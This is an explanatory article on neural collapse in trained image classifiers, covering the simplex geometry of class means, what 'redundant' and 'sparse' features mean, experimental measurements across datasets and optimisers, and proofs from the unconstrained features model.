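# Neural collapse and whether trained classifiers keep redundant features

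## Simplexes, class means and redundant features

Neural collapse is a geometric pattern in neural networks trained to classify inputs. Late in training, the network's internal representations of the training examples in each class shrink toward a single point. The points for the different classes settle at the corners of a regular simplex, the figure that extends the equilateral triangle and the regular tetrahedron to any number of dimensions. Papyan, Han and Donoho reported the pattern in image classifiers and named it in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020).

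Some researchers take neural collapse as a clue to what a network discards. If every training photograph of a car ends up at the same point, the network may have kept just enough information to recognise a car and dropped whatever repeated it. Other researchers find plenty of repetition inside the same kind of network. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because "feature", "redundant" and "sparse" each have more than one meaning in this literature.

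### A classifier in two parts

A deep classifier consists of a feature extractor followed by a linear layer. The feature extractor is every layer except the last. It turns an input $x$, such as the pixels of a photograph, into a list of $p$ numbers, $h(x)$, called the last-layer features. In ResNet50, a widely used image network, $p$ is 2,048. The linear layer has a weight vector $w_c$ and an offset $b_c$ for each of the $C$ classes. It computes a score for each class, $\langle w_c, h(x)\rangle + b_c$, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The boundaries this produces are always flat, so the feature extractor has to map the classes to places where flat boundaries can separate them.

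Training adjusts both parts at once to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy loss. The softmax function first turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss on an example is then minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. For example, if the correct class scores 2 and two other classes score 0, the correct class gets probability 0.79 and the loss is 0.24. Doubling all the scores raises the probability to 0.96 and lowers the loss to 0.04, even though the classifier's answer was already correct.

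The cross-entropy loss never quite reaches zero, so its gradient keeps changing the network's weights even after the network classifies every training example correctly. Papyan and colleagues call this period the terminal phase of training. Because some datasets contain mislabelled images that a network may never fit, they date its start from 99.6% training accuracy on ImageNet, a large image collection, and from 99.9% on their other datasets.

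The cheapest way to lower the loss in the terminal phase would be to inflate the scores for ever. Weight decay works against that. It adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights, so that training minimises, in the form given by Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*,

$$\sum_{n} \ell\big(W h_\theta(x_n),\, y_n\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|W\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2 .$$

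Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example with label $y_n$, $W$ stacks the classifier's weight vectors, $\theta$ collects the parameters of the feature extractor, and $\lambda$ is a small constant (Papyan and colleagues used 0.0005 for most datasets). Because large weights now increase the objective, training can lower it further by finding an arrangement that separates the classes well for a given size of weights. Zhao and colleagues found that weight decay was necessary for collapse in training runs of practical length.

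### Class means and the simplex

The class mean of "car" is the average of $h(x)$ over all the training photographs of cars. Researchers usually subtract the average over all classes, which leaves only what distinguishes the classes from each other. If every class has the same number of examples, the $C$ centred means add up to zero, so they span at most $C-1$ dimensions. For example, two centred means lie on a line, and three lie in a plane.

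A simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex for short, is an arrangement of $C$ unit vectors in which every pair has cosine $-1/(C-1)$. This is the widest angle that all pairs can share. The squared length of the vectors' sum is $C$ plus the sum of the cosines of all $C(C-1)$ ordered pairs. Since a squared length cannot be negative, the average cosine is at least $-1/(C-1)$, and it reaches that value only when the vectors sum to zero.

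For two classes, the vectors point in opposite directions. For three, the cosine is $-1/2$, and the vectors lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. For four, the cosine is $-1/3$, an angle of about 109.5 degrees, and the vectors point from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to its corners. Ten classes, the number in several standard image datasets, need nine dimensions, and the pairwise cosine is $-1/9$, an angle of about 96 degrees. With a thousand classes, the angle is only slightly more than 90 degrees.

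Papyan and colleagues write the standard simplex as the columns of a matrix,

$$M^\star = \sqrt{\frac{C}{C-1}}\left(I - \frac{1}{C}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. For $C=3$ the first column is roughly $(0.82, -0.41, -0.41)$, and the other two have the large entry in second and third place. Each column has length one, and the product of any two is $-0.5$, as it should be. The simplex in a trained network may be rotated or rescaled relative to this one.

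According to *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues, 2026), the simplex requires at most one more class than there are feature dimensions, and the same number of training examples in each class. Language models don't meet the first condition because they choose among far more possible next tokens than they have dimensions, and other geometric figures replace the simplex.

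Neural collapse is the joint occurrence of four properties:

- **NC1.** The features of the training examples shrink to their class means, so that the variation within a class becomes negligible.
- **NC2.** The centred class means form a simplex.
- **NC3.** The classifier's weight vectors line up with the centred class means and differ from them only by a common scale.
- **NC4.** The classifier picks the class whose mean lies nearest to the input's features.

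All four properties hold only approximately in a real network. In the review *Neural Collapse*, Kothapalli (2022) pairs each property with a number that should approach zero. For NC1, this number compares the scatter of features around their class means with the scatter of the class means.

NC4 follows from the properties above it. If features and class means are measured from the overall average, the squared distance from a feature vector $h$ to a class mean $\mu$ is $\|h\|^2 - 2\langle h,\mu\rangle + \|\mu\|^2$. The first term is the same for every class, and so is the last, because the means of a simplex have equal length. The nearest mean is therefore the one with the largest product $\langle h,\mu\rangle$. By NC3, that product is the classifier's score up to scale, once the offsets account for the overall average.

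A ten-class network may have 512 last-layer neurons, but its simplex occupies only nine dimensions, so most of the width looks unnecessary for the training task. An experiment in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) supports this. Cutting the number of features to the number of classes and fixing the classifier as a simplex from the start saved over 20% of memory on ResNet18 without hurting generalisation. However, all 512 neurons can still be active in a layer that satisfies NC1 to NC4, with each neuron holding some mixture of the same nine coordinates.

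### What "redundant" can mean

In work on collapse, a feature is a number computed from the input. Zhang and Bottou (2023), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, define it as a function from inputs to real numbers and call a set of such functions a representation. Interpretability researchers use the word more loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions in activation space, elements of a learned dictionary and parts of a circuit as things called features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) applies the word to any internal representation of a concept that a human can interpret. A property of the input itself, such as the wheels or headlights in a photograph of a car, is better called a cue. A network may combine several cues into one feature or compute several features from the same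 cue.

Redundancy can mean that neurons duplicate one another. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) found groups of last-layer neurons that carry the same information and differ only by independent noise. A large enough random subset of the neurons could replace the whole layer. This redundancy among neurons doesn't imply that the network detects redundant features of the input, since a thousand duplicated neurons might all respond to wheels and none to headlights.

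The repetition may also be in the data, where several cues predict the same label. Zhang and Bottou (2024), in *Finetuning with Very-large Dropout*, describe an extreme case in which a linear classifier receives $n$ features, each of which perfectly predicts the label by itself. Once training has driven the loss to zero using one feature, no error remains for learning the others, an effect known as gradient starvation. The classifier then fails on test data where that feature is missing and reads as zero, even if other features that predict the label are present.

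A feature can also be redundant relative to a linear prediction, meaning that the best linear classifier does no better with it than without it, given all the other features. Zhang and Bottou base their formal account of when two representations carry equivalent information on this test. Suppose one neuron responds to wheels, another to headlights, and a third outputs the sum of the two. The third is not a copy of either, but it is redundant because a linear classifier can move any weight on the sum to the two parts. Noisy copies of a feature are not strictly redundant by this test if their noise is independent. Averaging $k$ of them shrinks the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, so an additional copy still helps a little.

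The result of the linear test also depends on the data and on which other features are present. If every training photograph of a car shows both wheels and headlights, and no other photograph shows either, then a wheel feature adds nothing to a headlight feature. It would help if the representation had no headlight feature, or if the photographs were cropped to remove the headlights but not the wheels. In their dropout paper, Zhang and Bottou call a feature strongly relevant if it improves on all the others together, and weakly relevant if it improves only on some smaller subset of them. They worry about the weakly relevant features because ordinary training gives little reason to keep them, yet they may become valuable when the data changes.

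Weight decay complicates this worry because, in a purely linear classifier, it favours using both of two identical features. Putting a weight of 1 on one feature gives a squared penalty of 1, while splitting that weight equally between the two gives a penalty of 0.5. Zhang and Bottou accept this, but add that the argument breaks down in networks with several layers, where a penalty on the inner weights encourages sparse representations. So we cannot infer from weight decay alone whether a deep network will keep repeated information.

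### What "sparse" can mean

Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022), in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, call features sparse when only a few distinct ones are active for any given input. They measure the average fraction of neurons with non-zero activation, counting a group of neurons as one if their activations correlate at 0.95 or above. A layer full of duplicated neurons can therefore score as very sparse, so such a score is not evidence against duplication.

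The other meaning is that few features remain at all. Andriushchenko and colleagues also study this, using a toy model with one coefficient for each of 200 inputs, only 20 of which affect the answer. With large training steps, the coefficients of the irrelevant inputs shrink toward zero for every example.

A layer can be sparse for each input and still use nearly all its neurons across inputs. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, trained networks with 4,096 neurons in the last hidden layer until they collapsed, and counted the neurons that never fired for a given class. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, an average of 56% of the neurons were silent for each class, but 4,095 of the 4,096 were silent for some classes and active for others. Looking at a single class would therefore understate how many neurons the network uses. These counts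 don't show whether the neurons duplicate one another or how many cues they draw on.

### The chain of claims

Zhang and Bottou connect these ideas in an argument about what a single training run leaves out. They cite collapse and the work on sparsity as signs that training impoverishes a representation: features that lower the training loss given everything else already present tend to stay, and the rest tend to go. They themselves call this account of the sparsity literature oversimplified. Laid out step by step, the argument runs:

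1. The last-layer features of a trained classifier collapse.
2. So each network keeps few features, and few that repeat information it already has.
3. So networks trained separately, from different random starting points, may keep different features.
4. So combining several networks, in an ensemble that averages their predictions or by joining their features into one longer vector, recovers information that any one of them lacks.

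Each link needs its own evidence, because each "so" can fail while the claim before it holds.

Neural collapse describes where a network maps its training examples. One network might recognise cars by their wheels alone, while another uses both wheels and headlights. If every training car has both, the two networks can map every training car to the same corner of the same simplex. They would then differ only on cars whose headlights are out of view, so measuring NC1 to NC4 on the training set would not reveal the difference. Finding out which cues a network has kept requires varying the cues or testing its features on a different task.

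Networks that each keep only a few features might all keep the same few, for instance because some cues are much easier to learn than others. Whether networks trained from different random starting points keep different features therefore has to be measured. A difference in the features' numerical values is not enough to show this, because two networks can hold the same information in rotated coordinates.

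Even when networks differ, a gain from combining them may come either from cues that one network has and another lacks, or from averaging out independent errors in networks that all rely on the same cues. The duplicated neurons that Doimo and colleagues found show the averaging effect within a single network, where predictions improve as more noisy copies of the same information are averaged.

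## Measurements of trained image classifiers

Papyan and colleagues drew their evidence from 480 image classifiers. They trained three kinds of network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven standard datasets. MNIST and SVHN contain digits, FashionMNIST contains clothing, and CIFAR10, CIFAR100, STL10 and ImageNet contain photographs of objects and animals. For each of the 21 pairings of network and dataset, they tried 10 learning rates (on ImageNet) or 25 (on the others) and reported the run with the lowest test error in its last epoch (pass over the training data). Runs lasted 300 epochs on ImageNet and 350 on the others.

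The 2020 experiments used the same number of training images in every class and no data augmentation, which made the pattern easier to see. Balancing the classes meant cutting MNIST to 5,000 images per class, SVHN to 4,600 and ImageNet to 600. Data augmentation is the common practice of training on randomly cropped or flipped copies of each image. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (Rupa, 2026) also leaves it out, because it inflates the variation within classes. The 2020 results therefore describe a cleaner setting than most practical training.

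### The statistics

Papyan and colleagues tracked six numbers during training, all of which are zero under exact collapse.

| Property | Statistic |
|---|---|
| NC1 | $\frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^\dagger)$, the scatter within classes relative to the scatter of the class means |
| NC2, equal lengths | standard deviation of the lengths of the class means, divided by their average length |
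| NC2, equal angles | standard deviation of the cosines over all pairs of class means |
| NC2, widest angle | average of $\lvert \cos + \frac{1}{C-1} \rvert$ over all pairs |
| NC3 | squared distance between the matrix of classifier weights and the matrix of class means, each scaled to length one |
| NC4 | share of test images on which the classifier disagrees with the nearest-class-mean rule |

They computed the NC2 statistics for the classifier's weight vectors as well as for the class means. Only NC4 uses test images.

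The NC1 statistic multiplies $\Sigma_W$, the covariance of the features around their own class means, by $\Sigma_B^\dagger$, the pseudoinverse of the covariance of the class means around the overall average. This divides the scatter in each direction by the spread of the class means in that direction. The class means span at most $C-1$ dimensions, and the pseudoinverse is zero in all the others, so in a ten-class network with 512 last-layer features, the statistic measures scatter in nine directions and ignores 503. Features could vary a good deal in those 503 directions without raising it. Rupa instead divides the total variance within classes by the total variance between them, which counts every direction.

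All six statistics fell toward zero during training and kept falling after the training error reached zero. Papyan and colleagues report these results as curves, but later work gives numbers. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto trained networks with six fully connected hidden layers. On CIFAR-10, the NC1 statistic in the last hidden layer fell from 21.3 to 0.034, a factor of more than 600. Their NC2 statistic measures how far the table of pairwise products of the class means is from that of a regular simplex, on a scale from 0 to about 1.41. It fell only from 1.01 to 0.19. So the features gathered around their class means far more completely than the class means formed a regular simplex.

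There is no agreed threshold for when collapse has occurred. Zhao and colleagues found that in realistic training the statistics level off at small positive values, which differ between networks and datasets. They therefore judge a network's collapse by comparing its values with those of the same network before training and with the lowest values in any of their runs.

### Why NC1 and NC2 imply the rest

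Papyan and colleagues proved that if NC1 and NC2 hold exactly, the best linear classifier for those features satisfies NC3 and NC4 too. The proof is shortest for squared-error loss, which penalises the squared difference between the scores and a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For fixed features, a result that Webb and Lowe published in 1990 gives the best weights as

$$W = \frac{1}{C}\, M^\top \Sigma_T^\dagger ,$$

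where the columns of $M$ are the centred class means and $\Sigma_T = \Sigma_W + \Sigma_B$ is the total covariance. NC1 makes $\Sigma_W$ zero, which leaves $\Sigma_T = \Sigma_B = \frac{1}{C} M M^\top$. Substituting this gives

$$W = M^\top (M M^\top)^\dagger = M^\dagger .$$

The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches its main directions. The pseudoinverse $M^\dagger$ is the transpose of $M$ with each non-zero singular value replaced by its reciprocal. For a simplex, all $C-1$ non-zero singular values are equal, so $M^\dagger$ is a multiple of $M^\top$. The weight vectors therefore equal the class means up to a common scale, which is NC3. Because the means also have equal lengths, NC4 follows from the expansion of the squared distance in the previous section.

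For cross-entropy, the proof starts from a known result about gradient descent on fixed features that a linear classifier can separate. The weights approach the direction of the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest total squared weight among those that score the correct class at least 1 above every other. On collapsed features, this requires $\langle w_c - w_{c'}, \mu_c\rangle \ge 1$ for every pair of classes. Adding up these conditions, and using the fact that the centred means $\mu_c$ sum to zero, gives

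$$\sum_c \langle w_c, \mu_c \rangle \ge C-1 .$$

The smallest weights that meet this single condition are proportional to the class means. When the class means form a simplex, those weights also meet each of the original conditions exactly, so they are the max-margin solution.

Both proofs assume that training finds the best classifier for the features, but some optimisers fail to find it. Zhao and colleagues compared SGD, the plain form of gradient descent that Papyan and colleagues used, with AdamW, a popular method that adapts the step size for each weight. For each optimiser, they selected the run that came closest to NC3. The AdamW run had slightly better values than the SGD run for NC1 (0.01 against 0.02) and NC2 (0.14 against 0.19). Its features had collapsed, but its classifier was poorly aligned with them, with a much worse value for NC3 (0.49 against 0.13).

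Zhao and colleagues also found that NC4 held whenever training accuracy approached 100%, regardless of the other statistics, so a classifier's agreement with the nearest-class-mean rule is weak evidence of collapse. NC1 and NC2 are the most relevant to which features a network keeps, since NC3 and NC4 concern the classifier on top of those features.

### Accuracy after zero training error

Papyan and colleagues suggested that collapse brings better generalisation. They compared test accuracy at the first epoch with zero training error and at the last epoch. The changes, in percentage points, were:

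| Dataset | VGG | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | +0.16 | +0.39 | +0.05 |
| FashionMNIST | +0.39 | +0.35 | +0.17 |
| SVHN | +0.71 | +1.06 | +0.06 |
| CIFAR10 | +0.80 | +0.72 | +0.05 |
| CIFAR100 | +0.82 | +0.02 | −0.63 |
| STL10 | +2.85 | +0.25 | +3.02 |
| ImageNet | +2.86 | −0.96 | −2.66 |

Accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 pairings, with a median gain of 0.35 points and a mean of 0.50. STL10 accounts for more than half of the total gain. On ImageNet, the hardest dataset, accuracy fell from 65.41% to 64.45% for ResNet and from 65.04% to 62.38% for DenseNet, but rose from 47.26% to 50.12% for VGG.

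The comparison also favours the last epoch. Papyan and colleagues chose each learning rate by the test error in that epoch, so they picked the runs that happened to end well. They also cut the learning rate tenfold twice during each run, and in some runs a cut may have come between the two epochs and contributed to the gain. The table shows that long training usually did no harm and often helped a little, but it cannot show that collapse caused the gains.

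Robustness also improved over the same period. It was measured on 100 test images per pairing as the smallest change that would alter the network's answer, relative to the size of the image. The median increase was 0.025 and the mean increase was 0.245, so a few pairings improved far more than the rest.

### A test that any centred set passes

An average cosine close to $-1/(C-1)$ between class means does not show that they form a simplex, though it is commonly used as a check. Abrahao (2026) points this out in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, a study of language models. Centred class means sum to zero, so if they also have equal lengths, the identity from the previous section forces their average cosine to be exactly $-1/(C-1)$, whatever their directions. Abrahao withdrew simplex claims from an earlier version of the study for this reason.

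Four unit vectors in a plane, at 0, 20, 180 and 200 degrees, have the same average pairwise cosine as the vertices of a regular tetrahedron centred at the origin. The first and third cancel, as do the second and fourth, so the set is centred. Of the six pairs, two are 20 degrees apart (cosine 0.94), two are 160 degrees apart (cosine −0.94) and two are opposite (cosine −1), so the average is $-2/6 = -1/3$. But unlike the tetrahedron's vertices, these vectors lie in a plane and form two tight pairs. If they were class means, the network would barely distinguish the first class from the second, or the third from the fourth.

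This objection doesn't apply to the 2020 measurements, because positive and negative deviations can't cancel in them. For the four vectors, the standard deviation of the cosines is 0.90 and the average absolute deviation from −1/3 is 0.85, whereas both would be zero for a tetrahedron.

Because the centred class means sum to zero, one of the 2020 statistics is largely redundant for them. If the means have equal lengths and equal angles between them, the angle must be the widest possible, so measuring it adds nothing. This reasoning doesn't apply to the classifier's weight vectors, which need not sum to zero. Zhao and colleagues use the size of the weight vectors' sum as another statistic, NC0, which must vanish if NC2 and NC3 hold.

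Centring can also hide how a layer's neurons encode the classes. Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026), in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, show that subtracting the overall average turns any set of equally long, mutually perpendicular class means into a simplex. For three classes, the raw means could be $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, which are 90 degrees apart before centring and 120 degrees afterwards.

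This matters for layers that end in a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Two vectors without negative entries can be perpendicular only if no neuron is active in both. A perfect simplex may therefore come from a layer in which each class has a separate block of neurons, or from one in which every neuron responds to several classes. NC2 is the same in both cases, although the first layer is much sparser for any input.

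### Unequal classes and too few dimensions

The 2020 datasets had classes of equal size, and most networks had far more features than classes. Changing either condition changes the geometry.

Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, analysed classes of unequal size in a simplified model that covers only the last layer. The model predicted an effect they call minority collapse, which they confirmed in experiments. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, summarise later theory. The features of each class still shrink to their mean, but the lengths and angles of the means depend on class size. With two class sizes, once the ratio between them passes a threshold, the weight vectors of all the small classes merge into one, and the classifier can no longer tell those classes apart. This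 differs from dropping a redundant feature because the task requires the lost distinction.

Li and colleagues propose averaging the loss within each class before averaging over classes. With 5,000 cars and 50 tractors in the training set, each tractor would then count a hundred times as much as each car. Li and colleagues prove that the minimum of this loss is the standard simplex for any class sizes. The proof assumes that the features can take any position, so it doesn't guarantee that a real network would reach this minimum.

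The simplex also needs at least $C-1$ dimensions. The networks in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* still collapsed when they had only as many features as classes, one more than this minimum. Some applications have far fewer features than classes. *Generalizing and Decoupling Neural Collapse via Hyperspherical Uniformity Gap* (2023) gives the example of face recognition, where a network may sort more than 85,000 people using 512 features. The paper proposes that the class means then spread out as evenly as they can over a sphere. With ten classes and two features, even spacing puts neighbouring classes 36 degrees apart, compared with 96 degrees between every pair in a nine-dimensional simplex. In *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023) found a related pattern in practical networks, where training maximises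 the smallest margin between any one class and the rest.

When the feature space has too few dimensions for a simplex, the arrangement of the classes matters. In a simplex, every class is equally far from every other, so swapping two of them changes nothing. On a circle of ten classes, cats might sit next to dogs or next to ships. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon*, compared networks whose class means formed the same figure but with the classes permuted or the whole figure rotated. The networks fitted the training set equally well but generalised very differently, so the shape formed by the training features doesn't determine how well a network classifies new images. The paper's theorem explains the effect of permutation but not that of rotation.

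### Depth, activation and weight decay

Collapse also occurs in layers before the last. In the six-layer networks of Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto, the NC1 statistic fell during training at every layer and was lower in later layers. Earlier layers therefore keep more of the variation within each class and may still contain detail that has faded from the last layer.

Adding layers after the feature extractor can leave the average scores for each class with fewer dimensions than the simplex. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, replaced the final linear layer of a ResNet-20 with a stack of fully connected ReLU layers and trained the network on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They measured the effective rank of the average scores, which is roughly the number of independent directions among them. The effective rank was about nine in the shallowest networks, matching the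 simplex for ten classes. Deeper stacks lowered it, more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, while wider layers generally raised it.

Their explanation, worked out for linear layers, is that low-rank matrices lose less size when multiplied together. If a matrix has a fixed total size, spreading that size over fewer directions makes each direction stronger, and the advantage compounds with each multiplication. For $C$ classes, $L$ weight matrices and an arrangement that uses $r$ equally strong directions, the scores are larger than the simplex's by a factor of

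$$\left(\frac{C-1}{r}\right)^{L/2}.$$

With ten classes, three matrices and two directions, this is about 9.5. Larger scores lower the cross-entropy loss even when the angles between classes are smaller, so training a deep stack can favour confident answers over wide separation. Across 45 networks trained on MNIST, lower rank tended to go with worse generalisation. Most networks in the 2020 experiments had skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, and Garrod and colleagues suggest that these may explain why the experiments didn't show this effect.

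Rupa varied one setting at a time, mainly in fully connected networks on MNIST, and counted a ReLU network of five or more layers as collapsed when the ratio of within-class to between-class variance fell below 0.01. Each run began with 200 epochs of cross-entropy loss and then switched to squared-error loss, because cross-entropy alone did not produce collapse. In a 600-epoch run with cross-entropy, the ratio never fell below 0.076, although training accuracy was 100% from the tenth epoch.

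By that criterion, a five-layer network took 297 epochs on average to collapse, and a seven-layer network took 340. Widening the layers from 128 to 1,024 neurons cut the time from 383 epochs to 257. The ratio fell below 0.01 in ReLU networks but levelled off just above 0.05 in networks with SiLU, a smooth alternative. Weight decay led to collapse only within a range. Collapse took 380 epochs at 0.00001 and about 290 at 0.00005, but at 0.0005 the ratio levelled off near 0.03.

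Papyan and colleagues did see collapse with a weight decay of 0.0005, and they used cross-entropy loss throughout. The optimiser is one likely reason for the discrepancy, since they used SGD and Rupa's fully connected networks were trained with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight by the size of its recent gradients.

Zhao and colleagues studied this dependence in almost 3,900 training runs. They mainly compared Adam, which adds the weight decay penalty to the gradient before rescaling it, with AdamW, which shrinks the weights directly in a separate step. In the same network trained on FashionMNIST, NC1 ended at 0.04 with Adam and 0.20 with AdamW, and NC3 ended at 0.29 with Adam and 0.78 with AdamW. Zhao and colleagues conclude that AdamW does not produce neural collapse. In their best AdamW run, however, the features did collapse, and the failure was in the classifier weights.

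They also moved gradually from AdamW to Adam by keeping the total weight decay fixed and shifting it from the decoupled form to the coupled form. The collapse statistics improved smoothly, but accuracy on held-out images hardly changed. Two networks can therefore have similar accuracy but differ considerably in how far they have collapsed. Any inference from collapse to discarded features applies only to networks trained in a way that produces collapse.

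### Finer classes inside collapsed ones

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested whether each cluster of features in a collapsed network holds only the class label. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs: airplanes with dogs, automobiles with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They then trained a ResNet-18 on these coarse labels, which did not distinguish airplanes from dogs. If collapse removed everything but the label, airplanes and dogs should have become indistinguishable in the last layer.

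The network collapsed to five clusters by the usual NC1 and NC2 statistics. But Yang and colleagues measured the average squared distance between features of the original ten classes and found that airplane features were, on average, closer to each other than to dog features. The ten classes emerged early in training and later partly merged into five, but the finer structure was still visible after 1,000 epochs.

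They then tried to recover the ten classes without using the original labels. Within each of the five clusters, they compressed the features to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that keeps neighbouring points together, and split the result into two groups. They used these groups as new labels for a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the network's frozen features. The probe reached more than 93% accuracy on the original ten-class test set, about as accurate as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. They had to know that each cluster contained two classes, and they matched the recovered groups to the real classes using the matching that gave the highest accuracy.

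A linear probe can separate classes that were merged for training even when the NC1 statistic is very small, because the statistic measures relative size and a probe can magnify small differences. Suppose airplanes and dogs are merged into one class and that, along one direction, they average 5 together while all other images average −5. Airplanes average 5.05 and dogs 4.95, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. The variance within the merged class is then 0.0026, about one ten-thousandth of the variance of 25 between the two class means. Yet airplanes and dogs are ten standard deviations apart, and a threshold at 5 separates them almost perfectly. The information that distinguishes them may also lie in directions along which the means of the training classes don't differ, which the NC1 statistic ignores. Only exact collapse in every direction would erase this information, and no finite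 training run achieves that.

Yang and colleagues found the finer structure in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and its strength varied with the learning rate and weight decay. They also proved a result for a simple case, a network with one hidden layer trained on data from four well-separated groups that share two labels. Under certain conditions on the size and spread of the groups, gradient descent gives different hidden features to groups with the same label.

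Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto found signs that the variation left within each class can become less orderly during training. They split each class at random into two halves, computed how strongly the neurons' activations correlate within each half, and compared summaries of the two. Correlations don't depend on scale, so they can reveal structure inside a cluster however small it has become. If a stable fine structure dominated the remaining variation, the halves should agree, but by the end of training their disagreement had grown to 81 times its initial value on MNIST and 242 times on FashionMNIST. Neurons that become inactive for a whole class account for part of the effect, but most of it remained on those two datasets after neurons inactive for many classes were excluded. The networks were fully connected and trained on ordinary labels, so the result doesn't contradict the coarse-label experiment,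 but it is a reason not to assume that every collapsed network holds recoverable detail.

Airplanes and dogs look so different that a network trained to give them the same label probably has to recognise each separately. The difference between them may survive because the network needed both sets of features. Yang and colleagues tested a more natural grouping with CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes come in 20 groups of similar things. A ResNet-18 trained on these groups mixed bicycles with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, but kept bicycles and motorcycles apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. When they trained on 20 random groups instead, the network separated the original classes much better. This fits the view that a network keeps the features it needs to compute the label, and that collapse shrinks the traces of that computation without removing them.

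The coarse-label experiment shows that collapsed features can hold more information than the label. It leaves open whether a network that already recognises cars by their wheels also learns to use the headlights, because the difference between an airplane and a dog is not a redundant cue like the headlights.

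## Proofs that the simplex is optimal

A network with far more parameters than training examples can map its training images to almost any positions in feature space. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (Mixon, Parshall and Pi, 2020) idealizes this flexibility by treating the last-layer features of each training example as free variables, which training adjusts directly along with the classifier's weights. The only part of the training data left in the problem is the labels. Most proofs about neural collapse start from this unconstrained features model.

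### The unconstrained features model

The version in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* is close to ordinary training. It uses cross-entropy loss and minimises

$$\frac{1}{Cn}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(Wh_{c,i}+b,\;c\big)+\frac{\lambda_W}{2}\|W\|^2+\frac{\lambda_H}{2}\|H\|^2+\frac{\lambda_b}{2}\|b\|^2 .$$

Here $h_{c,i}$ is the feature vector of example $i$ in class $c$, each class has $n$ examples, and $H$ collects all the feature vectors. Weight decay normally penalises the parameters of the feature extractor, but this model has no feature extractor, so it penalises the features directly. This is a reasonable substitute because small weights in every layer imply small features, as long as the inputs are bounded.

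The other assumption is that a real feature extractor could place the features anywhere. An experiment in the same paper supports this. Networks with enough parameters collapsed even on random labels, where the images in a class have nothing in common.

Mixon and colleagues originally used squared-error loss without penalties. Many arrangements then reach zero loss without collapsing, because features can differ in any direction that the classifier ignores. They still obtained collapse by starting gradient descent close to zero. In runs with 15 features and three classes of three examples each, smaller starting values led to an end point closer to collapse. Mixon and colleagues traced this to the first steps of training. In equations that approximate those steps, one part of the starting values grows exponentially while the rest stays bounded. In that part, all examples of a class share one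 feature vector, aligned with the classifier's weights for that class. Adding penalties simplifies the analysis, because collapse then becomes the only optimum.

### Why each class shrinks to a point

Fix the classifier and consider one class, such as cars. The loss on a single car, as a function of its feature vector $h$, is

$$\log\sum_{j}\exp\big(\langle w_j,h\rangle+b_j\big)-\langle w_{\text{car}},h\rangle-b_{\text{car}} .$$

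The first term is convex in $h$ and the others are linear or constant, so the loss is convex. The loss at the average of several feature vectors is therefore at most the average of their losses. All cars have the same label and hence the same loss function, so replacing every car's feature vector with the class mean $\mu$ cannot raise the total loss on cars.

The penalty, meanwhile, falls. For any $n$ vectors with mean $\mu$,

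$$\sum_i\|h_i\|^2=n\|\mu\|^2+\sum_i\|h_i-\mu\|^2 ,$$

and the replacement removes the last sum. For example, two cars at $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$ have a total squared length of 20. Moving both to their mean, $(2,2)$, reduces it to 16. The objective therefore drops by at least $\frac{\lambda_H}{2}\sum_i\|h_i-\mu\|^2$, which is positive unless all the cars were already at the same point. So every minimum satisfies NC1. This argument works for any classifier and doesn't require classes of equal size.

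The argument depends on the penalty on the features, because with $\lambda_H=0$ they could vary in any direction that the classifier ignores without changing the loss. It also depends on being able to move one car's features without affecting anything else. In a real network, moving them means changing weights that also process every other image.

### Why the class means form a simplex

Once each class is at a single point, the remaining question is where to put the $C$ points. Call $\langle w_c-w_j,\mu_c\rangle$ the margin of class $c$ over class $j$. The offsets turn out to be equal at the optimum and so have no effect on the predictions. Leaving them out, the loss on class $c$ is

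$$\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq c}e^{-\langle w_c-w_j,\,\mu_c\rangle}\Big).$$

The objective treats all classes alike and the loss is convex in the margins, so for a given average margin, the average loss is lowest when all margins are equal. If $m$ is the average margin over all pairs, the average loss is at least $\log(1+(C-1)e^{-m})$, and it reaches this value only when every margin equals $m$.

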